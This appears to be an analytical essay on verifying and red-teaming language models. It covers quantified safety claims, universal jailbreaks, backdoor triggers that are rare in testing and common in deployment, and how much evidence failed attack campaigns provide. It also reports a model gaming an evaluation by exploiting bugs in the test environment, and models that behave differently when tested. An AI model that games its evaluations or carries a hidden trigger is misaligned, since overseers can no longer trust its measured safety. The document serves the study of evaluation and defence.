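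Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, analyses a relational claim called non-interference, which requires that a network's output not depend on the secret part of its input. For the help desk, the public part *x_P* could be a customer's message and the secret part another customer's record:

$$\forall x,x':\quad x_P=x'_P\;\Longrightarrow\; N(x)=N(x')$$

To check this, a verifier can run two copies of the network with the same public input but independent secret inputs, and look for a case where the outputs differ. Wurm proves that this check is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so in the worst case it is about as hard as checking an ordinary universal claim. The same is true of monotonicity (raising one input never lowers the output) and counterfactual fairness (changing a protected characteristic never changes the decision).

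An assistant that picks its tokens at random would fail non-interference even if it leaked nothing, because the same message can get different replies by chance. Generalized non-interference allows for this. It says that for any two runs π and π′, there exists a third run π″ with the secret *h* of the first and the output *o* of the second:

$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'\,\exists\pi'':\quad h(\pi'')=h(\pi)\;\wedge\; o(\pi'')=o(\pi')$$

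This claim is both relational and mixed. If it holds, no one can rule out any secret by seeing an output. But it is too weak for most language models. With unrestricted sampling, nearly every response has a nonzero probability whatever the secret is, so the claim would be true even of an assistant that reveals the secret 99% of the time. A useful version would compare how probable each response is under different secrets, instead of only requiring that it be possible.

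### What verification software accepts

Bollig gives a simple example of a mixed claim about a network *N*, that every output is reachable:

$$\forall y\,\exists x:\quad N(x)=y$$

The related claim that no two inputs produce the same output compares two runs but needs only "for all". Verifiers can check this claim, but not the one about reachable outputs.

*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) presents a language for writing claims about neural networks. Its compiler, also called Vehicle, translates each claim into queries for the verifier Marabou, which can check only whether there exists an input that meets certain conditions. If a claim uses only "there exists", the compiler keeps it in that form. If it uses only "for all", the compiler negates it, so that Marabou searches for a counterexample. If it uses both, the compiler reports an error, because negation would swap the quantifiers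 and still leave a "for all" in the query.

Later versions accept slightly more. The manual for version 0.14.1, Vehicle's *Quantifiers*, still bans both quantifiers from the same property if they cover infinite sets. The current manual, in Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, bans them only when one is inside the scope of the other:

| Claim | Version 0.14.1 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| ∀*x*: *f*(*x*) ≥ 0.5 | accepts | accepts |
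| ∃*x*: *f*(*x*) ≥ 0.75 | accepts | accepts |
| (∀*x*: *f*(*x*) ≥ 0.5) and (∃*y*: *f*(*y*) ≥ 0.75) | rejects | accepts |
| ∀*y* ∃*x*: *f*(*x*) = *y* | rejects | rejects |

The combined claim in the third row is easy to check because it splits into two queries, but the claim in the last row can't be split because the choice of *x* depends on *y*. Users can't avoid the ban by rewriting this last claim as "for all *y*, it is not the case that for all *x*, *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*". That version uses only "for all", but it means the same thing, and the current compiler rejects it too. *Vehicle* (2024) reports that some specifications run to more than 300 lines, so the compiler also explains where the two quantifiers became nested.

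Quantifiers over finite lists cause no such trouble, because the compiler replaces them with "and" or "or". If the company has only two system prompts, *s*₁ and *s*₂, "every message has a safe system prompt" becomes a claim with a single quantifier:

$$\forall m:\quad \text{Safe}(s_1,m)\;\vee\;\text{Safe}(s_2,m)$$

Users can also write nested quantifiers over infinite sets if they don't need a verifier to check them. The current edition of Vehicle's *Quantifiers* lists full support for training towards such claims and for exporting them to theorem provers such as Agda, Rocq and Isabelle. But training towards a claim doesn't prove it, and someone usually has to construct the proof after export.

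Support for relational claims has improved much more. In 2022, Marabou's query format allowed only one run of one network, so it couldn't express a comparison. Daggitt and colleagues pointed out that this limit came from the format, not from the verifier's method. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) introduced an algorithm that translates claims about several networks, or several runs of the same one, into VNN-LIB, a query format that many verifiers share.

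*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) then added support for multiple networks to the shared format itself. Until then, users who wanted to compare two runs had to merge two copies of the network into one file. They can now declare that two networks are the same, which lets the verifier reuse its analysis of one copy for the other. But users can still only query whether there exists an input that meets all the conditions, and the conditions can't contain quantifiers.

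### Why each alternation makes checking harder

Checking a counterexample to a universal claim takes only one run of the network. A counterexample to "every output is reachable" is an output that no input produces, such as −1 for a network that computes ReLU(*x*). No single run can show that −1 is unreachable. That requires proving that none of the infinitely many inputs gives −1, which is itself a universal claim. With a third alternating quantifier, checking one candidate would mean settling a mixed claim.

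Complexity theorists arrange such problems in the polynomial hierarchy. Claims with one block of quantifiers belong to NP or coNP, which form the first level. Each alternation between "for all" and "there exists" can raise a problem by one level. Wurm shows that this rule gives an upper bound on the difficulty of many kinds of claims about ReLU networks.

Finding a backdoor is one of the problems Wurm places at the second level. An attacker who tampers with a network's training data can plant a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixels, that makes the network assign any image containing it to a class the attacker has chosen. The network has such a backdoor if there exists a patch that works for every image. Similarly, a model has a universal jailbreak if there exists a framing that works for every request.

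Wurm proves that when each pixel of the patch comes from a finite list of values, detecting a trigger is as hard as any problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. So unless the hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt, no method can solve every case with a polynomial number of calls to a verifier for universal claims. It is not known whether the problem is equally hard when pixels can take any real value.

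Bollig's lecture notes describe another way alternation can increase the computation needed. One algorithm for checking claims about ReLU networks builds an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, that accepts exactly the values for which a formula is true. To handle "there exists", it erases a variable from the automaton, and to handle "for all", it also has to negate the automaton. Bollig notes that the two operations together can make the automaton exponentially larger. Each alternation requires both, but researchers have proved that for this logic the smallest suitable automaton is at most doubly exponential in size.

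### Replacing "there exists" with a strategy

Coenen and colleagues check mixed claims about systems that run step by step, such as circuits. They treat "for every run there exists a matching run" as a game. Abelard builds a run one step at a time while Eloise builds a second run and tries to make it match. At each step she knows what he has done so far but not what he will do next.

If someone supplies a strategy σ for Eloise, the checker has to verify only that it always works. With φ for the required match between the two runs:

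$$\forall\pi:\;\varphi\big(\pi,\sigma(\pi)\big)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\forall\pi\,\exists\pi':\;\varphi(\pi,\pi')$$

The claim on the left uses only "for all", so standard tools can check it. If it is true, the mixed claim is also true, because for any run π the strategy produces the matching run that the mixed claim requires.

The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the assistant opens each conversation with a tip about either deliveries or returns, and the customer then asks about one of the two. For every conversation there exists an opening tip on the right topic. But the assistant must give the tip before it sees the question, so no strategy always picks the right one. Coenen and colleagues use an example that resembles the game with 0 and 1, in which Eloise's first output must match Abelard's second.

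Failing to find a strategy therefore doesn't refute the mixed claim. The failure can still matter to the company, because a real assistant also has to respond before it sees the customer's next message, so a guarantee that the right opening exists in hindsight would be of little use.

If the mixed claim is what matters, the checker can give Eloise a prediction about Abelard's future steps, called a prophecy variable, and require her to succeed only when the prediction is correct. In the example, the prediction is the topic that the customer will raise, and Eloise's strategy is to give a tip on that topic. Coenen and colleagues prove that adding a prediction doesn't change whether the mixed claim is true, as long as the prediction concerns only Abelard's run. If the prediction could also concern Eloise's run, she could win by making it false. Even with prophecy variables, Eloise has no winning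 strategy for some true claims, though this never caused a problem in Coenen and colleagues' experiments.

A strategy greatly reduces the computation needed. For claims with one alternation, the only general algorithm known before Coenen and colleagues' work had to build the complement of the whole system, which they describe as completely impractical for realistic systems. With a strategy, checking the claim takes as much computation as checking a universal claim about the system and the strategy together.

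Tests of the method used clean and manipulated versions of a car's emission-control program. The claim was that emissions don't jump unless the inputs change significantly, allowing for some randomness in the program. Earlier researchers had replaced this mixed claim with a stronger universal one, and had to show separately that the replacement was valid. Checking the exact claim with hand-written strategies took between 1.8 and 160 seconds. The circuits had at most 25 one-bit memory cells, so these results are little evidence of how the method would perform on systems the size of a language model.

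The help-desk company could still use the idea. It could write a program *w* that rewords each customer's request before the assistant sees it, and then test a claim with a single quantifier:

$$\forall r:\quad \text{Helpful}\big(w(r)\big)$$

One unhelpful answer refutes this claim about *w*, but it doesn't show that no wording of the request would have worked. The company may still care more about *w*, since a good wording helps customers only if someone or something finds it.

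### Proposing and attacking in turn

Claims that start with "there exists", such as "some system prompt is safe for every message", call for a different method. Programmers who use it to generate code call it counterexample-guided synthesis. It keeps a list of messages, which is empty at first, and repeats these steps:

1. Propose a system prompt that passes the behaviour test on every message in the list. If there is none, stop: the claim is false.
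2. Attack the proposed prompt by looking for a message on which it fails. If there is none, stop: the prompt proves the claim.
3. Add the message to the list and go back to step 1.

The proposing step handles only a short list of messages, and the attacking step handles only one system prompt, so neither has to settle a claim with nested quantifiers over unlimited sets.

Suppose the company is considering four system prompts, and that customers can send only four messages. To pass, the assistant must keep other people's addresses private but tell customers their own:

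| System prompt | Direct request | Role-play | Portuguese request | "What's my own address?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Be helpful | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| B: Never give out an address | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| C: Give addresses only to their owners | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| D: As C, in every language | passes | passes | passes | passes |

If the company proposes the first suitable prompt each time, the loop could run like this:

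| Round | Messages in the list | Proposed prompt | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A | Direct request |
| 2 | Direct request | B | Own address |
| 3 | Direct request, own address | C | Portuguese request |
| 4 | Direct request, own address, Portuguese request | D | none |

The loop ends with prompt D, which is safe for all four messages. The loop never had to add the role-play message to the list. If the company had only prompts A, B and C, the loop would stop in round 4 because none of them passes all three messages in the list, and the claim would be false.

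In this example the attacking step checks every message, which nobody can do for a real assistant. If the attackers don't know Portuguese, they find nothing wrong with prompt C in round 3, and the loop stops with a prompt that leaks addresses. When the search is imperfect, failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

However, an imperfect attack doesn't weaken a refutation. If every available prompt fails on at least one message in the list, the claim is false, regardless of how the attackers found those messages. The proposing step must consider every available prompt, though. If an engineer writes the prompts by hand and runs out of ideas, a better prompt may still exist. The behaviour test must also be accurate, because a false alarm can eliminate a good prompt.

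Each round eliminates at least one prompt, so the loop always ends if the number of prompts is finite, but it may run forever if the number is infinite. Even a finite search can take a very long time. Wurm showed that a loop that uses a perfect verifier to look for backdoor triggers can't always finish within a polynomial number of rounds, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### Sampling requests and searching for wordings

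For a model too large to verify, testers usually sample the class covered by "for all" and search the class covered by "there exists". To test whether every legitimate request has a wording that works, the company could draw 300 requests at random and try ten wordings of each.

Testers can misjudge a claim that every request has some wording that works. Their sample may leave out the counterexamples, which are requests that fail in every wording, and the claim then looks stronger than it is. They may also miss a witness by not trying the wording that works for a request, which makes the claim look too weak.

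Suppose one request in 1,000 is impossible, meaning that no wording gets a helpful answer. For another 5% of requests, only one wording in ten works, and for the rest, every wording works. The sample of 300 then has a 74% chance of containing no impossible requests. But ten random wordings of a difficult request have a 35% chance of all failing, so on average about five of the difficult requests will look impossible. The company would probably report that about 1.7% of requests are impossible, when the true share is 0.1%, and its list of problems would contain only requests that customers could have rephrased to get a helpful answer.

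The errors affect different requests and have different remedies, so they don't cancel. Trying 50 wordings instead of ten would nearly eliminate the false problems, but the sample would still have a 74% chance of missing the real ones. Drawing 2,995 requests would give a 95% chance of including at least one impossible request, but with ten wordings each it would also produce about 52 false problems. The company has to increase both the number of requests and the number of wordings per request, and the number of test runs grows with their product.

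With *q* for the true share of impossible requests and μ for the chance that the search misses a working wording of any other request, the reported share is on average:

$$q+(1-q)\mu$$

The reported failure rate can't be lower than *q*, the fraction of requests for which no wording works, so an upper limit calculated from the reported failures is also valid for *q*. If testers find a working wording for every one of 299 randomly drawn requests, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of requests are impossible. This holds however good their search was, because no search can find a wording that doesn't exist. A lower limit on the reported failure rate isn't necessarily valid for *q*, since every reported failure could be a case where the search missed a working wording.

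When "there exists" comes first, the company might test 100 system prompts and choose one that passes. That prompt may have passed by luck, just as some of the 100 contexts could. The company should test it on a new sample before making any claim about it. Even if the prompt passes again, the company can't claim that it is safe on every message.

Which error is more dangerous depends on whether the claim describes safety or a failure. For "some system prompt is safe for every message", missing a counterexample is more dangerous, because it makes an unsafe prompt look safe. For "some framing breaks every prohibited request", missing a witness is more dangerous, because the witness is a universal jailbreak that an attacker could still find.

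## What it shows when a search finds no failure

A failed search can't prove a universal claim, such as that no attack works. Suppose the help-desk company pays a team of specialists to attack its assistant for a week, and they don't extract a single private address. An attack they didn't try might still work. Likewise, a model might write working malware under some prompt even if its developer's testers couldn't get it to. A failed search can support a narrower claim about how much effort success would take, but only if the searchers would probably have found a weakness had there been one.

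### Adding a budget to the claim

Here are the company's claim and a more modest one:

$$\forall a:\ a \text{ fails} \qquad\qquad \forall a\in A(M,B):\ \Pr[a \text{ succeeds}]\le\varepsilon$$

The first claim covers every attacker *a*. It is almost certainly false for a model that samples its tokens without restriction, since an attacker could repeat one request until the model fails. The second, a budgeted claim, covers only attackers who use methods *M* and spend at most *B*, and it allows each of them a small chance of success.

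In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. Its own automated search used more than 700,000 chip-hours on A100-class chips. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. That last result covers only this one attack, which the engineers had already seen.

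A budget can be an amount of money, time or computing power, or a number of attempts. It also has to specify what the attackers know and what access they have. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives budgets in hours. He says in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The testers eventually broke every system, so asking only whether a model could be broken would not have distinguished between them.

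### How much a failed campaign should change a belief

Kaur extends the analysis of clean benchmarks to adaptive campaigns, in which attackers choose each message in the light of the model's earlier responses. The value of a failed campaign depends on two probabilities. One is the chance *q*₁ that the campaign would succeed against an unsafe model, and the other is the chance *q*₀ that it would succeed against an acceptable one. The second needn't be zero, because an acceptable model may fail occasionally and a judge may raise a false alarm. After *n* independent campaigns have failed:

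$$\text{odds that the model is unsafe}=\text{initial odds}\times\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1. An unsafe model would survive a campaign 10% of the time and an acceptable one 90% of the time, so a failed campaign divides the odds by nine. If *q*₀ is 0.85 instead, an acceptable model would survive only 15% of the time. Survival is then unusual for either kind of model, and a failed campaign divides the odds by just 1.5. Starting from even odds:

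| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Failed campaigns | Odds divided by | Probability that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 7.6 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 1 | 50% |

Five campaigns of the kind that is worse at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones provide less evidence than one campaign of the other kind, even though both kinds break unsafe models 90% of the time. So a red team (people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses) can't show how much evidence its failed attacks provide by citing a high success rate against weak models.

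These rates are illustrative. If campaigns as good as the first kind exist, one that finds no failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed benchmark prompts without a failure, assuming the worrying failure rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%.

### Checking whether the testers can find a weakness

To estimate *q*₁, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the weakness or ability they are looking for. The help-desk company could use an old version of its assistant that is known to leak addresses. If the specialists can't get that version to leak addresses either, their failure against the new version is little evidence that it doesn't leak them. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

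A few control campaigns give only a rough estimate of *q*₁. If nine out of ten succeed, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. With *q*₀ at 0.1, a failed campaign would divide the odds by nine if *q*₁ is 90%, but only by about two if it is 56%. The control also makes the testers look more effective than they are if its weakness is easier to find than any in the new model, or if the new model behaves differently when it detects a test.

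Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. But an upper limit on *q*₀ is enough to give a lower limit on how much evidence a campaign provides when it finds no failure.

Testers also have to count campaigns instead of messages. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last response, has run one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first. If five independent campaigns of 100 messages each find no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that another such campaign would succeed is 45%. Treating the 500 messages as independent trials would give a limit of 0.6%, but that limit applies to isolated messages and is of very little use for estimating the risk from a persistent attacker.

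### The FAR.AI leaderboard

Timm and colleagues, who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ran the same 1,500 attacks against four flagship models in summer 2026. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

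Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the researchers screened the attacks in three stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of them.

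| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The results for Grok and Gemini are a partial positive control, because they show that the search can find universal jailbreaks when safeguards are weak. The zeros for the other two models are therefore good evidence that those models are much better defended against this type of attack.

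If 1,000 random attacks include no universal one, that is weaker evidence that none exists than that they are rare. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the share of attacks that are universal is 0.3%. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that could still be 300,000 universal attacks.

The cost limit of $14,200 comes from the same rule. It depends on how much the researchers searched, so every domain without a universal jailbreak gets the same figure. That includes biology for Grok 4.5, which was the easiest of the four models to break overall. The limit also assumes an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. Expert selection raised the share of universal jailbreaks from 6% to 77% for Grok and from 2% to 46% for Gemini, so a skilled attacker might spend far less. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cautions that finding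 no universal jailbreak is not a certificate of safety.

The automated judge may have missed some successes. When people checked 600 responses, they found it had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score above 75%. The sample included 200 responses from the earlier models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a real success. The check therefore couldn't measure how often the judge misses successes against well-defended models, where a miss would matter most.

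### Why government testers broke GPT-5.6

The UK AI Security Institute also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards, and it found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round. OpenAI reports this in the system card, and a company has little reason to exaggerate weaknesses in its own product. The two searches differed in almost every respect:

| | FAR.AI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Week of 13 July 2026, after launch | Several rounds before launch, with fixes in between |
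| Access | Ordinary API | Also the safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels |
| Attacks | 1,500, fixed in advance | Developed during testing |
| Tasks | Written answers in five domains | Cyber tasks, including long ones that the model carries out as an agent |
| Result | No universal jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

FAR.AI and Davies also use "universal" differently. FAR.AI counts the share of separate requests on which an attack works. Davies uses the term for a jailbreak that lets someone carry out a harmful process requiring many interactions with the model. An attack could pass FAR.AI's test by producing dangerous answers to single questions and still fail partway through a long task.

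The results are therefore compatible. FAR.AI's result supports the claim that a search that uses a stated set of fixed attacks and costs a few thousand dollars is unlikely to find a universal jailbreak in the launched model. The institute's result shows that skilled testers with inside information could break the earlier versions within hours. Neither result establishes how long an expert without that information would need to break the launched version. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks by launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

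GPT-5.5 is a similar case. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Timm and colleagues later found no universal jailbreaks in that model either. OpenAI had updated the safeguards after the institute's test, so the weakness may have been gone by then. If it was still there, GPT-5.5 was a positive control, a model with a known weakness, and FAR.AI's search missed that weakness.

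### When attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for using attack success rates to compare how safe models are or how effective attacks are. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately.

Their main example breaks the first condition. A published study reported that one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B chat and a rival method on 31%. The researchers had judged the most promising of 392 responses to each request for the first method, but a single response for the second. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, an attacker who generated 392 would get at least one harmful response 98% of the time. The two figures therefore can't show which method is better.

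Repeating a request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B chat 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts per request, and most scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges weren't identical, but it suggests that anyone who reports the best of many attempts should also report the success rate from repeating the plain request the same number of times.

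In another experiment, making the sampling more random hardly changed the average success rate of a single attempt, except at the most extreme settings. It considerably raised the success rate for the best of 49 attempts. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave others a small chance where they had previously had almost none, and an attacker with 49 attempts benefits from small chances. A company that limits users to one attempt could therefore rank the same two settings differently from one that allows unlimited retries.

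The second condition fails if the requests or the judge are poor. The earlier study's dataset contained ten supposedly prohibited requests about political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering only one of them would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy. They also show how a judge can create a difference between two equally vulnerable systems. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each:

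| | Real successes the judge catches | Failed attacks it wrongly counts | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its responses. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would hide this problem, so testers need to measure both kinds of error separately for each system.

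### How instructions to the red team affect the result

The instructions that attackers receive are also part of the method. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these instructions by keeping the attacking model and its procedure fixed. They rewrote instructions from five real red-teaming exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker generated 100 attacks from each version and ran them against five open-weight models. After the researchers removed faulty responses, 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks remained.

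Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. Changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31).

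The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about the harms. The researchers assigned the harms and levels of detail themselves, but whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which of the five exercises they came from, so other differences between the exercises could explain those results. Changing the harm also changes what the attackers are trying to achieve, so a higher rate may mean that the goal is easier to achieve rather than that the instructions are better.

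Feffer and colleagues conclude that when a red team finds few harms, the result partly reflects the instructions it was given. If the help-desk company tells its specialists to look for leaked email addresses, they may never try to obtain phone numbers. The company's budgeted claim should therefore include or at least describe the instructions, along with the hours and the tools.

### From "not elicited" to "not able"

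A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some safety cases rely on an inability argument, which aims to establish that the model isn't capable of causing a certain harm. If the argument is sound, the developer doesn't have to worry about jailbreaks for that harm, because there is no dangerous ability for them to unlock. It has this form:

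1. To cause the harm, the model would have to perform task *T*.
2. Testers tried to get the model to perform *T*, and they failed.
3. If anyone could get the model to perform *T*, the testers would have succeeded.
4. Therefore, nobody can get the model to perform *T*.

The third premise is needed to infer "absent" from "not elicited". Without it, the argument shows only that attempts to elicit the failure did not succeed. The premise can be badly wrong, as when better software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a security benchmark from 5% to 71%.

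OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in testing could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets. This corresponds to the second premise. How far it supports a claim about what the models can't do depends on how good the testers' tools and methods were. The model solved more than 80% of the tasks in CyberGym when nothing blocked it, so for those tasks OpenAI can't argue that the model is unable and has to rely on its safeguards.

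The second premise can also be hard to establish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own. OpenAI reports that the model cheated so often, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment, that METR didn't consider the measurement robust. METR used other evidence to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

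Kaur argues that failed attempts, however many prompts the testers use, are almost no evidence about whether a model could produce an output under any elicitation procedure. "Under any procedure" sets no minimum on how often the output would appear, so it could be too rare for the testers to see. One reproduced success is much stronger evidence. If the testers' procedure gives a false positive 5% of the time, a success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 20.

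A positive control can supply the missing minimum. Suppose a campaign elicits the ability 90% of the time from a comparable model known to have it, and never gives a false positive. Each independent campaign that fails on the new model then divides the odds that it has the ability by ten. But for the most dangerous tasks there may be no control, because there may be no model that can perform them. Testers can then look for an easier task that *T* requires and that some existing model can do. If campaigns that reliably elicit the easier task from the existing model fail to elicit it from the new one, the third premise has some direct support.

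The conclusion still needs to state what resources it assumes attackers have. Attackers may later have better tools than the testers did, and millions of users can make more attempts than any red team. If a developer releases the model's weights, attackers can also retrain the model. Tests that used only prompts would therefore leave out one of the main ways to give it the missing ability.

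## Whether a guarantee from testing holds in deployment

Suppose the help-desk company draws 520 prompts at random from last year's customer messages, and the assistant leaks no addresses. With 95% confidence, its leak rate on messages like those is below 0.57%. Within a month of launch, half of the messages come from scammers looking for customers' addresses. The test result still holds for last year's mix of messages, but the assistant no longer receives that mix. Kaur lists representing the inputs in deployment as a condition on the test inputs, separate from sample size.

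### Linking the test inputs to the deployment inputs

Suppose the assistant leaks an address whenever a message mentions a parcel locker, and never otherwise. If only one test message in 1,000 mentions a locker, a sample of 520 messages will probably contain none. In deployment, the leak rate equals the share of messages that mention lockers, which could be zero, or close to 100% if the company starts delivering everything to lockers. A bound on the leak rate under one prompt distribution therefore implies nothing about the rate under another unless some assumption links the two.

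The simplest such assumption is that no set of inputs is more than *k* times as likely in deployment as in testing. Every failure happens on some input, and no input has become more than *k* times as common, so the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of *k*:

$$\forall A:\ P_{\text{use}}(A)\le k\,P_{\text{test}}(A)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{use}}\big[R(x)\big]\le k\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{test}}\big[R(x)\big]$$

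Here *A* is any set of inputs, and *R*(*x*) is again the probability that a response to *x* fails the behaviour test. If *k* is 10, the company's limit of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. The company would need about 5,200 clean prompts instead of 520 to get back to 0.57%. Once *k* exceeds 174, the limit from 520 prompts is above 100% and therefore useless.

The assumption fails for every value of *k* if deployment includes inputs that had no chance of appearing in the test, such as messages in a new language or about a new product. It also tends to fail when people attack the system, because attackers choose their inputs. If an attack prompt would turn up once in a billion test draws and attackers make it one in every 100 deployment messages, *k* must be at least ten million.

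A different assumption allows for some entirely new inputs. If every set of inputs is at most τ more probable in deployment than in testing, the failure rate can rise by at most τ. With τ at two percentage points, a failure rate of at most 0.57% in testing means at most 2.57% in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a version of this rule for testers who have only an approximation of deployment traffic. To learn *k* or τ, testers need information about what people will send, which the model's responses don't provide.

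### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava analyses how wrong testers can be when they have no such information. The unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one except on inputs with a certain property, called the trigger, which makes it behave worse. At most a share ε of test inputs have this property, but at least a share δ of deployment inputs do. Nobody needs to have planted the trigger. In one of the paper's examples, a developer tests a self-driving car on very few snowy roads, but the owner drives it in snow on nearly every trip.

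Suppose the testers draw *m* inputs at random from the test distribution and use the results to estimate the failure rate in deployment. Whatever method of estimation they choose, its average error is at least this large for either the safe model or the unsafe one:

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

*L* is the difference between the failure rates with and without the trigger. The factor (1 − ε)^*m* is the chance that none of the test inputs contains the trigger. When that happens, the two models give identical results, so the testers must report the same estimate for both, even though the true rates differ by at least δ*L*.

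Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001) but in half of deployment inputs (δ = 0.5), and that it turns a model that never fails into one that always does (*L* = 1). With 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. For at least one of the two models, the estimate will be off by an average of at least 11 percentage points. With 30,000 tests, which have a 95% chance of including the trigger, the bound falls to 0.6 percentage points. The trigger is 5,000 times as likely in deployment as in testing, so a company that could justify setting *k* at 10 would have ruled out such a trigger.

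Testers who choose each input based on earlier responses might find the trigger sooner. To prevent this, Srivastava scatters the trigger across all possible inputs at random, so that each new input has the same probability ε of containing it. The average error is then at least (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), which is about 0.00002 for the same numbers. This bound is much smaller because a trigger scattered evenly is, on average, as rare in deployment as in testing. Someone who ran no tests and called every model safe would be off by only 0.0001 on average. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adaptive testers will miss a danger that is common in deployment.

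Srivastava's cryptographic result covers that case using a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the trigger is active when applying the function to the second part gives the first. Whoever holds the key can make every deployment input a trigger, while testers would have to guess. The result assumes that such functions exist, which nobody has proved, and that the testers can't compute the function. Otherwise, they could pick any second part, calculate the matching first part and set off the trigger.

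Since testers can't compute the function, the cryptography isn't really needed. A model that misbehaves whenever a message contains a long random password would be just as hard to catch by sending messages, if the testers don't know the password. The result therefore applies to a backdoor whose owner controls what the model receives. Ordinary customers wouldn't set it off by accident.

The paper also proposes a solution for testers who can look inside the model. They need samples from deployment and a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activations and flags inputs on which the trigger is active. They also need the probe's error rate to correct for its mistakes. But the paper's correction doesn't work in general. Suppose a tenth of deployment inputs contain the trigger, the model always fails on those inputs and never on others, and the probe is right 90% of the time. The true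 failure rate is 10%, but the corrected estimate is 1.2%.

Testers who have deployment samples and can judge the responses don't need a probe to estimate the average failure rate. About 740 random samples are enough to measure it to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. A probe would be more useful for finding triggers before release, when testers don't yet have deployment samples.

### Models that adapt to being tested

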